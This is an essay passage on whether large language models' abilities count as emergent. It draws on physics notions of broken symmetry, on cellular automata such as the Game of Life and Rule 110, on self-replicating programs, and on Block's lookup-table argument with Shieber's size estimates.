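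Language models are knowledge-in systems. Training adjusts every weight to fit a vast collection of human writing, so the structure of a model's new ability may have come from the text. Krakauer and colleagues consider the extreme case. If language completely described the world, a large enough network could copy every detail and would need no simplified model of its own. The more the text already contains, the weaker the claim that a model's abilities are emergent. Sudden improvement doesn't strengthen the claim either, because a program missing its last control loop also starts working as soon as someone adds the loop, and nobody calls that emergence.

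Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence. Their examples include insect colonies that find food efficiently because each insect leaves a chemical trace, and flocks in which each bird follows simple rules about its neighbours. But in these cases scientists can state the local mechanism, the global property and the connection between them. Krakauer and colleagues want the same kind of explanation for language models, and they think that no test of outward behaviour can supply it.

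They go too far when they write that if extensive training is "programming" a global property, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". They count the insect colony as emergent, though evolution shaped the insects at least as thoroughly as training shapes a network. A defender of emergence in networks can add that the first stage of training aims only at predicting the next token, so an ability to translate is a by-product. They reply that nobody knows how much of the translating the training text had already spelled out. They add that networks can approximate practically any function, and that training on language may have programmed many functions into them without anyone intending it, though they admit they have no definitive evidence for this.

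### Five conditions and some verdicts

Krakauer and colleagues propose that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

- *Scaling*: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously as a control variable changes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
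- *Compression*: the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- *Novel bases*: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
- *Generalisation*: what the system acquires on one task helps it to solve different ones.

Whichever conditions hold, they require a coarse-grained description of what happens inside the network. This rules out double descent, a popular candidate for emergence. As networks grow, their error on new data falls, then rises as they fit accidental features of the training data, and then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues reject this as evidence because linear and polynomial regression, elementary methods of fitting lines and curves to points, can show the same pattern.

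Two other results impress Krakauer and colleagues more. Guth and Ménard, in work that was still in preparation, found that the peak of the double descent curve coincided with a change inside a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The covariance spectrum of its weights, which describes how their variation is spread across directions, went from exponential to scale-free. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability. The other result is a drop in a language model's test loss, accompanied by a new internal representation of syntax. They call this a candidate for an emergent capability because the new structure also seems to allow a simpler description.

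Krakauer and colleagues are less certain about OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a good case of emergence through compression, and it has nothing to do with scale. But Krakauer and colleagues note that another study described the supposed model of the board as a large "bag of heuristics", and they think there is only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves. This second doubt is inconsistent with their description, a few lines earlier, of the same representations as "causally relevant".

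Their standard concerns internal structure, so no improvement in what models can do would satisfy it without a matching discovery about how they do it. That is reasonable for deciding whether a capability is emergent, but the standard has no bearing on whether the model has the capability. If the model has it, a critic who said that a token predictor never could was wrong, even if the model learned it directly from its training text.

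### "Less is more"

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that even a clear emergent capability would not amount to *emergent intelligence*. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems with small modifications. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists applied by analogy to gravity, electricity and sound. A pocket calculator uses many efficient methods of arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new task. A gifted mathematician is usually rather poor at calculation but can explain a great deal with a few ideas. Krakauer and colleagues use "more is different" to describe emergent capabilities and "less is more" to describe intelligence.

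Krakauer and colleagues consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. Part of their evidence is that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, needed an overwhelmingly large causal graph to describe a model's workings faithfully, even in simple contexts. They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error. As the subjects learned, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, came to reflect which set was in use. People given the rule in words developed the same organisation of activity within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated such an effect in a language model.

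A written prompt immediately changes how a chatbot handles a problem by changing the activity inside the network while the weights stay the same. Testing the comparison with the hippocampus would require checking whether instruction and training produce the same internal organisation. The premise that intelligence means doing more with less is also disputable. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) grants that it fits the everyday distinction between getting many answers right and grasping a few deep ideas, but the paper's subtitle describes general intelligence as "an Archipelago of Experts", which suggests many separate skills. The distinction matters less for questions about danger, since a machine that can break into computers by brute force is still dangerous.

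### Havlík's case for emergence

Havlík, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as phenomena elsewhere in nature. An ability such as recognising cats depends on interactions between neurons and does not belong to any single neuron or layer. These interactions matter because each neuron's fixed function is nonlinear, meaning that its output is not proportional to its input. If two layers only multiplied their inputs by tables of weights *A* and *B*, the result would be *B*(*Ax*) = (*BA*)*x*, which a single layer could compute, and the same would be true of any number of layers.

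Nonlinearity also makes training extremely sensitive to its starting point. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as redrawing all of them. He compares this with the weather. Nobody can work out the network's abilities from the behaviour of every neuron, or the reverse, so he calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". He adopts Bedau's idea that some behaviour can be derived only by simulation, and adds that for a network this means training it.

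He denies that scale alone explains emergence. If developers had only ever built large models, those models would have the same abilities, but nobody could define the abilities as emergent by comparison with smaller models. One of his examples is "grokking", which Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022. Long after a network had memorised its training examples, its accuracy on new examples sometimes rose suddenly from chance towards 100%, although the network was no larger. Training time is a single number, like temperature, so grokking resembles the heating of a magnet more closely than scaling does.

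Havlík also answers Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a model's use of examples in the prompt, together with its memory and linguistic knowledge. He replies that a network without input does nothing, and that at the level of neurons an instruction is no different from the rest of the text. This seems a good reason not to disqualify an ability just because a prompt brought it out. But his argument would count every behaviour of any network as emergent, which he more or less accepts when he concludes that the abilities "must be emergent" because networks satisfy a universal principle. By the same reasoning, a calculator's addition would be emergent, since a calculator also has nonlinear parts that cannot add individually.

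The sensitivity argument also proves less than he suggests. We can't forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but we can predict that January will be colder than July. Similarly, the details of a trained network may be unpredictable while its general level of performance is predictable, as the power laws suggest.

Havlík and Krakauer's Santa Fe group agree that a jump on a graph is a poor definition of emergence and that a good one must refer to what happens inside the network. Their own definitions are nearly opposite. Havlík calls the whole emergent when people cannot derive it from its parts, while Krakauer's group calls it emergent when someone can describe it with a few new variables. Anthropic's causal graph is overwhelmingly large, which supports emergence in Havlík's sense and counts against it in Krakauer's. Anderson's crystals are emergent in both senses,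 because they are hard to derive from the laws of their parts and easy to describe once someone has the idea of a broken symmetry.

### The Bar-Ilan study

In *More is different in AI* (*Physica A*, 2026), the physicist Ido Kanter finds that both disordered physical systems and finite AI models break symmetries spontaneously, but argues that they differ in how much the parts reveal about the whole. In an ordinary magnet at low temperature, watching a single spin for long enough shows which way the entire magnet points, and watching a thousand more adds nothing. Spin glasses are magnetic materials with a disordered pattern of interactions. In the standard model of them, the interaction strengths vary at random and the system can settle into many different low-energy states (*The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). Kanter says that in a spin glass, neither one spin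 nor many contain information about the equilibrium state of the whole. He therefore describes physics as "More is the Same". He argues that more is different in AI because each node in a trained network holds a little information about the task and further nodes add to it.

Kanter's group measured this in a companion experiment, *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They trained BERT-6, a small six-layer language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 90,000 paragraphs of Wikipedia. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which combine information from different words in a passage, and each head has 64 output nodes. The researchers froze the model up through the last layer's attention heads and trained a classifier to guess the hidden word from all 768 of those heads' outputs. Then they silenced every output except the ones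 they wanted to test.

| Heads left on | Tokens guessed correctly at least once | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough total score of about 150 for one head and 8,460 for all twelve. Twelve times 150 is 1,800, so the heads score far more together than the sum of their separate scores. But the test exaggerates the difference, because the researchers trained the classifier with all the outputs present and did not retrain it after silencing most of them.

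Their claims about single nodes are weaker. A single node recognised about 3.7 tokens with an average accuracy of 0.405, whereas a device that ignored the passage and spread its guesses over the same tokens would average 0.27. But about 97 per cent of the node's guesses were wrong, because it assigned almost every hidden word to one of its few tokens. In a separate classification task with 64 labels, a single node recognised about 4.5 labels with an accuracy of 0.36, against 0.22 for guessing.

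The symmetry is among the heads, since the training rule doesn't assign particular tokens to particular heads. If all 12 started with identical weights and training had no random element, they would stay identical, the layer would in effect have one head, and almost no learning would occur. Random starting weights make the heads differ, and each comes to specialise in its own set of tokens. This fits the definition of broken symmetry because the outcome is less symmetrical than the rule that produced it.

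But size plays a different role here than in Anderson's argument. In sugar and crystals, the large number of atoms keeps the lopsided state from flipping back. A trained network keeps its specialised heads because training has stopped, and Rosner and colleagues stress that the effect occurs in a finite network and even in single nodes. Bar-Ilan University's *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) accordingly attributes AI's power to parts that specialise and cooperate, and not only to size.

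Kanter's "More is the Same" does not contradict Anderson either, because the two physicists mean different things by "different". Kanter asks how much information the parts carry about the state of the whole, whereas Anderson asked whether someone who knows the laws of the parts could work out the concepts that describe the whole. For example, a magnet is "the same" by Kanter's test but "different" by Anderson's.

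### What carries over

Anderson's case against the constructionist hypothesis applies to networks at least as well as to metals. The physicists who failed for 30 years to explain superconductivity knew the laws but could not list the state of every electron. AI developers have every weight and the exact training rule, but they still find out what a model can do mainly by trying it. Havlík quotes Anthropic's researchers, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it led to the behaviour they saw. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) describes the field as arguably no longer ordinary engineering, because researchers now look for useful behaviours in models they have already built.

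*What's the difference*, a blog post comparing AI with physics and mathematics, objects that AI systems are closed. People train them and know exactly how they evolve, so a small-scale explanation must always exist in principle, even if it is not always useful. This is correct, but the same is not true of some physical theories. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) proved that many large-scale properties of an infinite Ising lattice cannot in general be derived from its microscopic description. Language models are finite, so the proof does not cover them.

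Anyone with the weights can compute a model's response to a given prompt. But an ability is a pattern across many prompts, and in practice nobody can run every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ different prompts of 20 tokens. Ganguli uses a standard suggested by Richard Feynman, that physicists understand a system when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Physicists can do this for many fluids by using a hierarchy of approximations. Ganguli proposes building similar hierarchies for AI, which would also supply the coarse-grained descriptions that Krakauer and colleagues demand.

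Broken symmetry works much less well as an explanation of what models can do. A sugar molecule's handedness is its broken symmetry, but a model's knowledge of French is not an asymmetry between its attention heads. The same network trained on chess games would presumably also develop specialised heads, so specialisation cannot explain why one model knows French and another knows chess openings. The explanation has to include the training data, which has no counterpart in Anderson's physics.

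Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability mentions neither a symmetry nor an order parameter, although the review *Emergence* says that they made the comparison with a phase transition rigorous and that it is "more than just a physics metaphor". A defender of AI can quote Anderson to show that people may know everything about the parts and still not understand the whole. To claim that a model has undergone a phase transition, the defender also needs evidence from inside the network.

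## Cellular automata as proof that simple rules can do complex things

Defenders of AI can also make their case without physics, by pointing to cellular automata. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. All the cells change together, one step at a time. John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam introduced these systems in the 1940s to study self-reproduction. They suit the emergence reply because anyone can check every step on squared paper, so a critic can't attribute the behaviour to some unknown ingredient, as they might with a brain or a metal.

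### The Game of Life

The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised and *Scientific American* introduced to the public in 1970. It runs on an unlimited grid of squares, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, state the rules in two lines, which amount to this:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
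- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

Three live cells in a row form a pattern that players call the blinker. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Every other dead cell touches at most two live cells and stays dead. The row becomes a column, and the same rules turn it back into a row at the next step.

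The glider has five live cells (marked #):

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell have one live neighbour each and die. Two dead cells have three live neighbours and come alive, one just above the bottom-left corner of the shape and one just below the middle of its bottom row. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down. The rules contain nothing about movement. The pattern travels across a grid of fixed cells, and different cells make it up at different times.

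Anyone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps can predict its path without tracking individual cells. If nothing gets in its way, it will have moved a million cells after four million steps. This is a new level of description in the physicists' sense, because a position and a direction replace the states of a whole region of cells.

### Building a computer out of gliders

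Life can also carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is *universal*, or Turing-complete. A proof that an automaton is universal shows how to translate any Turing machine and its input into a starting pattern, how the pattern's evolution follows the machine's steps, and how to read off the answer.

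According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway had been aiming for universality from the start and published the proof for Life in the 1982 book *Winning Ways*. The construction uses streams of gliders as signals, where a glider at a given place in the stream means 1 and a gap means 0. The Gosper glider gun, a pattern that produces one glider every 30 steps, supplies an uninterrupted stream, which is a row of 1s. When streams *a* and *b* cross so that gliders that meet destroy each other, a glider from *a* gets through only where *b* has a gap, so the crossing computes "*a* and not *b*". If *a* is the uninterrupted stream, the result is "not *b*". Sending that result across a stream *a* gives "*a* and not (not *b*)", which is "*a* and *b*". "And" and "not" are enough to build all the logic in an ordinary computer chip. *Winning Ways*, as quoted in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular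 Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022), calls the rest "just an engineering problem".

Myreen and Carneiro built an elaborate circuit inside Life that plays Life. Each simulated cell occupies a square of 3,150 by 3,150 real cells, nearly ten million in all. A loop in the middle stores whether the simulated cell is alive, wires carry that value to the eight neighbouring squares, and adding circuits count the live neighbours. A slow signal running round the edge acts as a clock, so the stored value changes only after the count has finished. They then used HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the circuit works.

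### Rule 110

An even simpler automaton, Rule 110, is universal too. It is an *elementary* cellular automaton, in which the cells form a single row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, which the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 110, as Cook (2009) describes it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same.

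Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and in the early 1990s he asked his assistant Matthew Cook to work out the details. According to Wolfram Science, the online edition of his book *A New Kind of Science*, Cook became increasingly convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram insisted that he continue, and Cook found the main result in 1994 with the help of a computer-aided design system he had written for the purpose. He later published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Cook knew the low-level rule perfectly and studied it with expert attention, yet for a time he was wrong about what it could do.

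His proof first translates a Turing machine into a *tag system*, which repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a list and adds a string to the end, chosen by the first symbol deleted. He then translates this into a *cyclic tag system*, which uses only the symbols Y and N. It cycles through a fixed list of strings and adds the current one whenever it reads a Y. Finally, he encodes the cyclic tag system as groups of Rule 110's own gliders, whose collisions do the reading and adding. The starting row needs a central pattern for the data and repeating patterns that extend infinitely on both sides.

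With so much translation, the encoding and decoding might be doing the computing instead of the automaton. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, note that researchers had often ignored this problem. They require the encoding and decoding to be simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. Rule 110 meets this requirement because the time its encoding and decoding take grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and the memory they use grows in proportion to that size.

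### Real patterns, and behaviour that people have to simulate

Philosophers have used Life to ask whether higher-level descriptions are true or only convenient. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing every element. By this standard, the glider is real. He then imagines a vast Life pattern that contains a computer playing chess. Predicting its next move by tracking the cells would take an enormous calculation, but someone who recognised the chess player could usually predict the move with almost no effort by asking which one was best. It is true that this pattern is only cells switching on and off, but that description leaves out the most useful thing to know about it, which is that it plays chess.

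A critic can reply that successful prediction is too weak a test. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be warm, and few people conclude that it really wants anything. Dennett's argument rebuts the view that all higher-level talk about machines is fanciful, but it does not settle whether a machine that plays chess experiences anything.

Mark Bedau uses Life for a different purpose, to illustrate weak emergence, which he restricts to behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. One of his examples is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. This number isn't apparent from the five cells, and people found it by running the pattern. The glider's movement, the example of emergence that writers cite most, fits Bedau's definition poorly because working out four steps by hand is enough to predict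 its path forever.

Life's universality rules out a shortcut that works for every pattern, though it is hard to prove that a particular pattern has no shortcut. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will halt. Life can simulate any such machine, so no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether a given target pattern will ever appear.

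### Computational irreducibility and its limits

Wolfram made the need for simulation into a general thesis. In 1981 he ran every rule of one simple kind on a computer, expecting simple behavior, and came across Rule 30, whose output looks random. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome faster than going through its steps. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he derives irreducibility from the conjecture that the computations in nature, brains and machines are all at most equally sophisticated, so none can systematically jump ahead of another. He also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little computation, and that science mostly studies these.

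Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such pockets in all 256 elementary rules. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with one larger cell, discarded some detail, and checked whether another automaton could predict the larger cells. Their test, which Carroll and Parola also use for a higher-level theory, is whether simplifying before running the system gives the same answer as simplifying afterwards.

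Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, replacing groups of cells with single cells that follow a rule of their own. Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every solid stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends and is easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that an irreducible system can be predictable at a coarse level.

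Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the easily predicted version they found for it keeps almost no information. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so a description that records only that sequence changes to all zeros after one step and stays there. Their result for Rule 146 is much more informative, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible. They found no coarser description for sixteen rules, including Rule 30 and its mirror images, and do not know whether more computing power would have helped. Their work does show that a system's broad outline may be predictable even when its details can only be found by running it.

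### An undecidable magnet

Gu and colleagues used automata to strengthen Anderson's claim about matter. They arrange the interactions in the Ising model, the simplified magnet, so that it computes. Each row of spins represents an automaton at one moment, and the next row represents the moment after. Blocks of spins between the rows interact so that their energy is lowest only when the output spins follow correctly from the inputs. An external magnetic field fixes the first row. When the whole sheet is in its lowest-energy state, it contains the automaton's complete history.

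Gu and colleagues then tie the magnetisation of the sheet to that history. The proportion of live cells over all time depends on what the automaton computes, so for a universal automaton no general method can calculate it. They add "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 1s or with 0s depending on a single cell and are large enough to dominate the total, so the proportion of live cells can be worked out from the magnetisation. A general method for calculating magnetisation from the interactions would therefore also give the proportion of live cells, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The same reasoning applies to several other quantities that physicists measure.

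This establishes the impossibility "in principle" that Anderson asserted without proof, but only for infinite lattices with specially designed interactions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many other lattices have exact solutions. They also accept that most scientists consider finite systems computable, but reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects their result to finite lattices, where the corresponding problems are NP-complete. A computer could always find an answer to such problems, but every known method can take impractically long on large cases. For finite systems, the result therefore supports a claim of difficulty, not impossibility.

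### What the counterexample refutes

The argument "it's nothing but arithmetic, so it can't reason" usually relies on an unstated premise that a system built on simple rules can do only simple things. Rule 110 refutes this premise as a claim about all systems, because it can be stated in two short sentences and can carry out any computation. Wolfram Science rejects two versions of the premise, the intuitions that simple rules cannot produce complex behaviour and that they cannot be universal. I think this part of the argument is as secure as anything in the debate.

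The rarity of interesting rules is a weak objection to the argument from cellular automata, because AI developers don't pick networks at random but keep the ones that work. Most of the 256 elementary rules do soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted automata into four classes and thought only the fourth "probably capable of universal computation".

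A more serious difficulty is that useful behaviour in Life needs a complicated starting pattern. Gliders often turn up by chance, but *X-Rule's Precursor is also Logically Universal* (2016) puts the probability of a glider gun emerging from a random pattern at practically zero. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) likewise notes that computing in Life takes "suitable and complicated initial configurations". A chess player built in Life would follow simple rules, but it could play only because millions of cells had been carefully placed. The R-pentomino and Rule 30 produce complicated behaviour from very simple starting patterns, but that behaviour isn't useful.

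Given this objection, the analogy should compare Life's rules to a neural network's fixed arithmetic, and Life's starting pattern to the network's billions of weights. Engineers put knowledge into the pattern of a Life computer, as training puts it into the weights. A critic who calls a chatbot "just multiplication and addition" describes the rules but leaves out the weights, which is where any ability would be. But citing Life does not show that training puts a given ability there.

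A universal automaton may also lack other abilities, such as reproduction. Cotler and colleagues built one in which nothing can reproduce in any interesting way. Its computing units work like the heads of Turing machines and mark the cells they visit. A unit halts if it comes near another unit or reaches a cell that another has marked. Each unit can compute anything computable on its own, but none can pass on the information needed to make a working copy. Similarly, an ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, but knowing this doesn't tell us which programs are on it.

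### Wolfram's neural network

Wolfram uses these ideas mainly to argue that AI has limits. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he says that AI will not eventually answer every scientific question, because some systems can't be predicted without working through every step. As a test, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. The network was given the first half of each run and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were basically right when the behaviour was simple, but when the behaviour was complicated they were often only vaguely right, and each error in the details led to more. More training helped, though Wolfram doubted that it would help much further. In a simpler experiment, networks failed to extend a curve, and he writes that there is no "emergent science" there, only "pattern matching".

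His experiment tests whether a small network can skip the steps, and he grants that an AI able to run the rule could predict everything, though with a lot of computation. Current chatbots can write and run programs, so they can do this. Irreducibility limits human scientists as much as machines, so it gives no reason to think that AI will fall short of people, only that neither will predict everything.

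### Programs that copy themselves

Blaise Agüera y Arcas's group at Google looked for an ability that nobody had designed into the starting pattern (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite itself. It then returned the two halves to the soup. The programs had no goal and received no score. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

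Takeovers were about as common without random mutations. In runs that lasted only 128 rounds, takeovers happened in just 3 of 1,000, which suggested that replicators were rarely present from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. One exception was SUBLEQ, a universal language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. Copies often took over when they put a replicator in the soup, but none ever appeared on its own. The same was true of a modified version with a 25-byte replicator.

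In July 2026, members of the same team corrected the explanation. The original experiment had noticed replicators only after they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that runs a program repeatedly beside random bytes and checks whether its copies still work. They could then count how many programs each method tried, on average, before the first replicator:

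| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Interaction found replicators about six times faster than blind guessing, but guessing with a better mix of bytes was far faster still. The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so copying begins in the right place. Choosing a better mix depends on a person knowing which bytes matter. Even so, Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, although replicators need it to spread.

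The objection about starting patterns does not apply to self-copying in these experiments, because nobody arranged the bytes to copy themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest, with AI in mind, that computers might become the foundation for "new forms of life", but neither paper tests a neural network. The failure with SUBLEQ also suggests why the result may not extend to abilities like conversation. A replicator can arise by chance when a very short program is enough, and no one knows of a short program that can hold a conversation. Training a language model does not depend on such chance discoveries, because each step adjusts the model to reduce a measured error.

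## Lookup tables and whether size alone can make a difference

A lookup table stores an answer for every possible input and only retrieves it. It is the hardest case for "more is different" because a table can grow without limit and still work the same way. Cells in the Game of Life affect their neighbours, and atoms in a crystal hold one another in place, but the entries in a table do not interact. If a language model is only what Doctorow calls a "statistical lookup table", its size is no reason to expect anything new from it.

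Programmers use small lookup tables to save time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, gives an example in his 2008 essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "giant lookup table"). A program can multiply two numbers from 1 to 100 on request, or it can look up the answer in a table of all 10,000 products stored beforehand. Within that range both methods give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart from the answers alone.

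### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. One reading of the test is that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

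The programmers of Ned Block's machine list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is enormous but finite, since people can type only so many letters in an hour. When a judge testing the machine types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies seem to come from a person.

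Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays at their level. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. Once we know the method, his play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He says that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent, as long as their processing has some minimum of "richness", though he admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is.

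Block's machine is a problem for the fourth step of the emergence reply, that large models have abilities smaller ones lack. A table with a hundred entries can't hold a conversation but Block's can, so conversation is an emergent ability of tables by Wei and colleagues' definition. Yet both tables work the same way, by looking up stored entries. A new ability that appears with size therefore doesn't prove that the system has been reorganised internally.

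Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example doesn't show that inner workings matter. But Block stipulates that the machine's typed replies are as sensible as a person's, so the fault in its behaviour would have to be something a transcript doesn't record.

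### The size of the table

Block's machine could not exist, at least in any universe like ours. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every input of just 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, would need 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those inputs are gibberish, and leaving them out would save space. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber puts the information in ordinary English at about one bit per letter, or five bits per word, because so much of it is predictable. A hundred tokens are about 75 words, or 375 bits, which leaves 2³⁷⁵ plausible inputs, or about 10¹¹³. That is still 10³³ inputs for every atom.

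A model with ten trillion (10¹³) parameters has fewer parameters than there are possible three-token inputs (1.25 × 10¹⁴), so it can't store a separate answer for each input of even that length. If a model answers well on long inputs it wasn't trained on, it must be doing something other than looking each one up in a list.

This conclusion is secure, but it rules out only a *pure* table of inputs. It does not apply to questions that were in the training data, whose answers a model may have stored. It also leaves open many unremarkable mechanisms, such as finding the most similar stored question and adjusting its answer slightly.

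Other estimates of the size of Block's machine are far bigger because the machine must cover a whole conversation. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test needs 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He points out that a branching tree avoids much duplication because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. On his figures, 50 sentences from the judge would still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

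Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, calculated the table's size under more realistic rules in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, which allows about 10³⁶⁷ different messages at each turn. For a conversation of 50 turns he gives a total of about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰, though (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ is 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰. Even measured in cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵.

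### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber turns the question round and asks how much conversation the largest possible table could survive. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. In the calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, he assumes that a machine can store one bit in every cubic Planck length, which is wildly generous. If it has radius *r* and can store α bits per unit of volume (with the factor of 4π/3 for a sphere included in α), it can last about

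*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / 16.7 seconds.

A machine as large as the universe would last 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider in his calculation, the machine would last only 0.6 seconds longer, because a thousandfold increase in storage adds just ten bits to the logarithm.

But a machine that size would be useless, because the answer might be billions of light years away. So Shieber requires a signal to cross the machine in time, which cuts the longest test it could pass to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could pass a test of up to 5.6 seconds. Shieber therefore writes in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", which he does not consider a Turing test.

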